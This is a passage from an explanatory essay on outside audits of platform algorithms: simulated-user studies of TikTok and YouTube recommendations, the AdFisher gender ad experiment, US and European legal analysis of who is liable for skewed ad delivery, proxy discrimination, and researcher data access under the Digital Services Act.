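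Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, created 21 TikTok accounts a week for 27 weeks. Each week they assigned three Democratic and three Republican accounts to each of New York, Texas and Georgia, and three untrained accounts to Georgia. On its first day, a partisan account watched up to 400 videos aligned with its party. For the next six days it watched videos from TikTok's main feed in batches of ten, with an hour's pause between batches to avoid bot detection.

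The researchers then combined votes from three language models to classify whether each recommended video was political and which side it favored, using English transcripts. Only about 23% of the distinct videos had these transcripts, but the researchers checked a large sample of the others and found a similar partisan mix. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more content matching their party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. (These figures are from the paper's abstract; its introduction gives 11.5% and 8.0%.) The pattern appeared in all three states and came mainly from videos attacking the other party.

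The two groups of accounts differed in more than party, because 400 Democratic videos also differ from 400 Republican ones in their creators, subjects and tone, and TikTok may respond to any of these. AdFisher's browsing experiments had the same weakness, but its experiment with the gender setting changed only that setting. Popularity could also explain the gap, because the Republican channels typically had more followers and likes. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the gap remained after they accounted for likes, views, comments, shares and followers, but outsiders cannot adjust for data that only TikTok has, such as how long viewers stay with a video.

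TikTok's defenses against bots also affected the study. Of 567 runs, 323 met the researchers' criteria. The rest failed because TikTok shut accounts down, the internet connection dropped, or too few videos remained for a comparison. Losing 43% of the runs could distort the result if TikTok removed one party's accounts more often than the other's. The researchers therefore matched Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and compared only as many videos as both had watched. They had planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok stepped up its bot detection after November 11 and they could collect no more data.

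Accounts that escape detection still behave unlike people. Mai and colleagues' accounts watched exactly 30 seconds of every video and had much shorter histories than most real users. Google sometimes inferred different demographic traits from the watch histories of nearly identical accounts, even when they watched the same videos at the same time from the same internet address. Researchers therefore need many repetitions to distinguish an effect from noise.

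### Separating the user's choices from the algorithm's

A feed responds to the user's choices, and this is the hardest difference from ads for an audit to handle. AdFisher's browsers collected ads by reloading a news page, which required no choices. A YouTube viewer picks the next video, and that choice changes later recommendations. If a simulated user always follows the recommendations and ends up watching partisan videos, the auditor still does not know what a real person would have chosen on their own, which might have been more partisan.

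In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this by basing their simulated users on real ones. They took 125 sequences of 120 videos each from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. Thirty-two sequences came from people who watched almost only centrist material and 93 from people who watched varying amounts of far-right material.

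For each sequence, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed rules: one always took the top video in YouTube's sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers repeated the procedure up to three times per person, because YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical histories. They then calculated

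preference = y(user) − y(rule)

where y(user) is the partisanship score of the videos in the real person's sequence and y(rule) is the score of the videos that a rule-following bot watched. A positive result means that the person's own path was more partisan than YouTube's recommendations alone.

The differences were small for the centrists but positive for viewers of far-right material, and they grew with the amount of far-right material viewed. In the researchers' regression, the estimated gap for the top sidebar video started at 0.029 and rose by about 0.003 for every far-right video among the first 60. Someone whose first 60 videos were all far-right would have an estimated gap of about 0.21 (0.029 + 60 × 0.003), meaning that following the recommendations would have led them to less partisan videos.

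In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the history was 30 or 120 videos long. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history.

The regression uses each video in a sequence as an observation, although each recommendation depends on what the bot watched before. This dependence may make the study's estimates look more precise than they are. The AdFisher team treated a whole browser as one observation because of this kind of dependence.

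The subtraction also does not show what people would watch on YouTube without recommendations. The people in the panel had recommendations beside every video they chose, so some of what the study calls preference may be the effect of earlier recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that users and platforms influence each other. They have stronger evidence that a heavy viewer of far-right videos who stopped choosing and followed YouTube's recommendations from then on would, on average, have moved toward the center. The main comparison included nobody selected for left-wing viewing, and it describes YouTube after the company changed its algorithm in 2019. The method would also be hard to apply to TikTok, where users influence the feed but do not pick the next video.

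Ibrahim and colleagues place their study among audits of social media, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues respond to earlier research on YouTube. Neither group presents its study as an extension of AdFisher. Researchers simulated users before AdFisher, so a shared design is not evidence of influence.

Fake accounts usually break a platform's terms of service, and American researchers worried that using them might also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Sandvig and several others sued the government over this. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, D.C., concluded that the researchers' plan to test hiring websites with fake accounts would not violate the act merely by breaking the sites' terms. Other courts do not have to follow a trial court's decision, and platforms can still close fake accounts they detect.

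## What an outside test can show about a platform's responsibility

Even a lawful audit with sound statistics does not show that a platform is responsible for the difference the audit finds. An accusation against a platform combines four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What AdFisher's gender experiment gave |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an input changed the output | A randomized experiment with a valid significance test | Strong evidence for the gender setting in May 2014 |
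| The platform's algorithm produced the change | A test that keeps targeting and rival bids the same, or the platform's own records | No answer |
| The change is unjust or unlawful | A moral argument, or a law that covers this treatment | Facts for that argument, but no verdict |
| The platform is liable | A law that applies to the platform, proof of its part, and no immunity | No answer |

Paired-ad audits later provided much of the missing evidence about the algorithm. But experiments cannot determine whether a difference is unjust or whether a statute covers the company that caused it.

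### The AdFisher team on blame and injustice

Datta and colleagues used the word "discrimination" in two senses. In the neutral sense, it occurs whenever belonging to a group causes a change in treatment. Showing men and women different clothing ads would count, though many people would accept it. In the moral sense, the treatment is also unjust. The team held that no scientific study can prove injustice, citing the philosopher David Hume's argument that we cannot derive how things ought to be from facts alone.

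They nevertheless called the coaching result discrimination in both senses, though they offered the moral claim as a personal judgment. Encouraging more men than women to seek coaching for well-paid jobs could widen the pay gap, and they knew of no justification for it. They would have objected just as much if an algorithm had merely learned that men were more likely to click. They also accepted that nobody might be at fault. Their position is consistent, since an outcome can be unjust without anyone intending it, but it doesn't settle who should correct the outcome.

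The team thought that blame depended on how the discrimination came about. Both Google and the advertiser were to blame if Google had made it easy for the advertiser to discriminate, only the advertiser if it had evaded Google's safeguards by targeting correlates of gender, and only Google if it had aimed the ad at men on its own. The team could not tell which had happened, but pointed out that Google and the advertiser each had enough information to audit the other with AdFisher. They did not claim that anyone had broken a law, and Google's policies allowed ads to differ by gender.

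### Who could have caused the gap

The three AdFisher authors returned to the case with Jael Makagon and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in Online Advertising*, listed the parties whose choices could have produced the gap:

- Google could have programmed its system to show the ad less often to women, or an employee could have set this by hand.
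- The coaching company, the Barrett Group, could have targeted men directly or chosen keywords and categories that correlate with gender, with or without meaning to.
- Rival advertisers could have outbid the company for women.
- Other users' clicks could have taught Google's system that men liked this ad more than women did, that women preferred other ads to it, or that some competing ads appealed more to women than to men.

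Several of these causes could have combined, and the five authors did not rule out a programming error or interference by hackers. Google plays some part in each of these explanations, because its system uses everyone's inputs to select which ad to show.

With any of these causes, the targeting might have used gender itself, a correlate of gender chosen because it reveals gender, a known correlate chosen for another reason, or a trait whose correlation with gender nobody had noticed. An advertiser who picks a correlate to hide a preference for men is discriminating deliberately, which is called masking, but one who picks it for an innocent reason can reach the same audience.

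Tschantz and his coauthors bought ads to test whether an advertiser could skew its audience by gender. Google's review did not appear to stop job ads explicitly targeted at one gender. A housing ad targeted at selected interests received over 23,000 views in about a day, 75% of them from men. These results show that the Barrett Group could have skewed its audience by targeting either gender or interests, but they don't establish whether it did so.

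The company told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that it had not targeted by gender. It said it had sought people over 45 with high pay and executive experience, a group in which men outnumber women. Google suggested that other advertisers had bid more to reach women.

The experiment's design limits the Barrett Group's explanation. All 1,000 browsers visited the same sites and differed only in their gender setting, so anything Google inferred from their browsing about age, wealth or work experience should have been the same in both groups. The company's criteria could therefore have caused the gap only if Google's system used gender as a stand-in for them, for instance by applying to a "male" browser what it had learned about real men. The identical browsing doesn't weaken Google's explanation, because rival advertisers could bid according to the gender setting itself.

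### Employment law and housing law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, prohibits job ads that indicate a preference based on sex. The five authors argued that choosing who sees an ad can indicate such a preference even when the text is neutral. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled against sex-segregated job columns in newspapers, and a federal appeals court later counted a city's refusal to advertise jobs outside a mostly white county as evidence of discrimination. Good intentions are no defense, because courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand the ad.

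This standard is hard to apply to online ads. An ordinary reader cannot see how Google chose the audience, and a woman who never receives the ad cannot interpret it. The authors suggested that users might infer gender targeting from their ad settings, but conceded that this reasoning could cover too many ads, since people might suspect targeting even when everyone receives the ad.

The bigger obstacle was that the provision applies only to employers, employment agencies, labor organizations and joint labor-management committees. The Barrett Group sold coaching and did not promise to find anyone a job, while Google ran a general advertising service. Tschantz and his co-authors thought neither was likely to count as an employment agency, and concluded that the AdFisher facts did not appear to show a violation. Some states, including California and New York, also forbid anyone to help others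 discriminate in employment, which could make a platform liable if its customers are covered employers.

The Fair Housing Act contains a similar ban on discriminatory ads, but it applies generally. A platform could therefore face a claim for steering housing ads by gender even where it would not face one for steering job ads. The platform might still have a defense under Section 230, the US provision that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.

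### Four scenarios under Section 230

Courts had held that a service loses this protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Craigslist kept its immunity when users posted discriminatory housing ads, because nothing in its service encouraged this. Roommates.com lost its immunity because it required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. Datta and colleagues (2018) applied the same test to four simplified explanations of why an audience might be skewed.

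If the advertiser chose men from a menu, Google had only provided a neutral tool and would probably be immune from legal liability. The AdFisher team would still have held both companies morally responsible.

If Google's machine learning alone chose the audience, Google would lose its immunity. The choice of audience makes an otherwise neutral ad unlawful, and the advertiser may not know about that choice.

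If the advertiser chose keywords that correlate with gender, Google's responsibility would depend on its role. Courts had treated Google's keyword suggestions as a neutral tool because advertisers could reject them. But Google might contribute materially if its own system then used the keywords to select viewers.

The authors argued that if rivals outbid the advertiser for ad space shown to women, Google would be as responsible as it would be without an auction, because advertisers set only their prices and Google decides who sees the ad. This is the most disputable of the four answers, since a court might see an auction with the same rules for every bidder as another neutral tool.

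The paper acknowledged that real cases probably mix these causes. Later paired-ad audits helped most with the machine-learning scenario because they found skew that competing advertisers' bids could not explain.

### When using a correlate counts as discrimination

A platform that deleted every gender setting could still treat men and women differently by using data that correlate with gender. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared the definitions that researchers and lawyers give for this. In his notation, a proxy P, such as zip code, stands in for a sensitive trait T, such as race, in a model that produces an estimate Ŷ, such as a credit score. He found no single correct definition, but several relationships that each make the term more fitting:

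- Capacity means that P can predict T.
- Use means that P influences Ŷ.
- The target is unused if the model does not use T itself.
- Bottom-line impact means that the model's results end up associated with T.

Other relationships explain why these hold. The model may use P because P predicts T or because it has no access to T, and using P may cause the impact.

One way to define use is

Pr[Ŷ = y | do(P = p)] ≠ Pr[Ŷ = y | do(P = p′)]

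where "do" means that somebody sets P to a value instead of merely observing it. The formula holds if setting P to p′ instead of p changes the probability of some result y. This is close to the idea of an effect behind information flow experiments, so an outside auditor who can control P can test for it.

An input's capacity to predict race and a model's use of that input are not enough to establish racial discrimination. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, and a medical model would use it to predict sickle-cell anemia. Tschantz thought it odd to call this racial discrimination, because the test bears directly on the disease. It therefore matters whether a model uses an input P because P predicts a trait T, such as race. To check this, he proposed training the algorithm on some data sets in which P predicts T and others in which it does not, then seeing whether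 the use of P disappears. There is no standard way to remove the connection between P and T from the data, and only someone who can retrain the algorithm can run the experiment.

Tschantz did not define the point at which proxy use becomes wrong or illegal. People generally agree that using a proxy to harm a group out of hostility is wrong, but unintentional cases are harder to judge. US employment law lets a company defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing a business necessity, and several legal scholars he cites expect predictive models to meet that standard easily. Other scholars would require the employer to explain why its model is not merely using factors as a proxy for race. Tschantz concluded that a ban on proxies as such would either forbid almost all classification or need an artificially narrow definition of a proxy, because almost any feature is at least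 a weak proxy for something.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) applies his elements of capacity and use to direct discrimination by algorithms in European law. Whether discrimination is direct or indirect matters there because a company can justify indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice disadvantages one group, if the practice is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. It generally cannot justify direct discrimination this way.

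### European rulings on Facebook job ads

In 2025, two European equality bodies ruled against Meta after complaints based on outside tests. The campaign group Global Witness had taken real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organization Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the tests in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Across several countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

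The two organizations took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which on February 18, 2025 found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. Their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarized the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in...*. The Institute treated showing job ads as a service, and Dutch law forbids service providers to discriminate, so the ban applied whether or not Meta was an employer or an employment agency. The tests established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it.

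Global Witness compared different occupations, so its tests could not rule out that Facebook had predicted who was qualified. The Dutch rules did not require the complainants to exclude every such explanation. Once the presumption existed, gaps in what outsiders knew about the algorithm worked against Meta, which had the information to fill them. The authors faced the same kind of gap in the 2018 analysis of AdFisher under American law, so they could only make assumptions about who might be liable.

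According to Bannor, Meta accepted at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location, to decide who sees which ads. Global Witness had also found differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, and the Institute's opinions are not legally binding.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, after a complaint based on Global Witness's tests. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes its finding that the system treats users "differently because of their gender" and that this is indirect discrimination. The quoted phrase comes close to describing direct discrimination. If gender is itself an input, as Meta accepted in the Dutch case, a future complainant could argue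 for that stricter category.

The French watchdog recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies make sure their job ads do not discriminate, NDTV reported in *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. The watchdog gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling that November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

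### An American lawsuit based on an audit

The U.S. Justice Department's housing case against Meta ended in a settlement, so it produced no judgment on whether the delivery algorithm broke the law. In a newer case, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges in *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users.

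MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Discriminatory College Ads* reported that the allegations come from the 2024 audit of college ads by researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California. The lawsuit relies on the District of Columbia's human rights and consumer protection laws rather than Title VII, and accuses Meta of providing "separate and unequal services" to Black users.

On July 24, 2025, the D.C. Superior Court denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case in full, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, by the plaintiff's lawyers at the Washington Lawyers' Committee. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would violate the law, so the ruling is not a finding that Meta steers ads by race. It lets the case move toward the exchange of evidence, when a plaintiff can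 demand internal records that no outside audit could obtain.

Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* presents the decision as a model for using state law against discriminatory algorithms. That claim is ambitious because the court ruled before trial, and the article's author used to work for one of the organizations representing the plaintiff.

### What inside access would add

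An investigator with access to a platform's internal records could answer much of what AdFisher left open. Auction logs, if the platform kept them, could include each advertiser's bid for a viewer and the system's estimate of how likely that viewer was to click. The investigator could then recalculate the audience with rival bids removed or with the estimates made equal for men and women. With access to the training process, the investigator could also run Tschantz's retraining experiment.

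Inside access would also help measure how large a disparity is. An outside auditor chooses which simulated users to test, but only the platform knows how common each kind of user is. Suppose a platform shows a job ad to 10% of men and 10% of women who visit daily, but to 10% of men and 2% of women who visit occasionally. An auditor who tests equal numbers of daily and occasional visitors will estimate a gap of 4 percentage points. If 90% of real users are occasional visitors, the true gap is 7.2 points, and if only 10% are, it is 0.8 points. The auditor would still be right that a gap exists, but testing more simulated users in the same proportions would not correct the estimate of its size.

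Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers apply through a national regulator for internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The platform can ask for changes to a request if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect only on October 29, 2025.

Enforcement began with another part of the article, which covers data that are already public. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get such data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. Public data do not include the bids and predictions needed to explain a skewed audience.

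Tests that need no permission would still be useful even if researchers had full access. Researchers cannot easily tell whether data prepared by a platform is complete, but they can buy ads or run simulated users and compare the results. They can also run these tests before anyone has a right to see documents. Global Witness and the college-ad researchers bought ads like any other customer, and their findings led to two rulings and a lawsuit. In 2015, the AdFisher team offered its results as a starting point for investigations by the companies or by regulators able to see inside the system.
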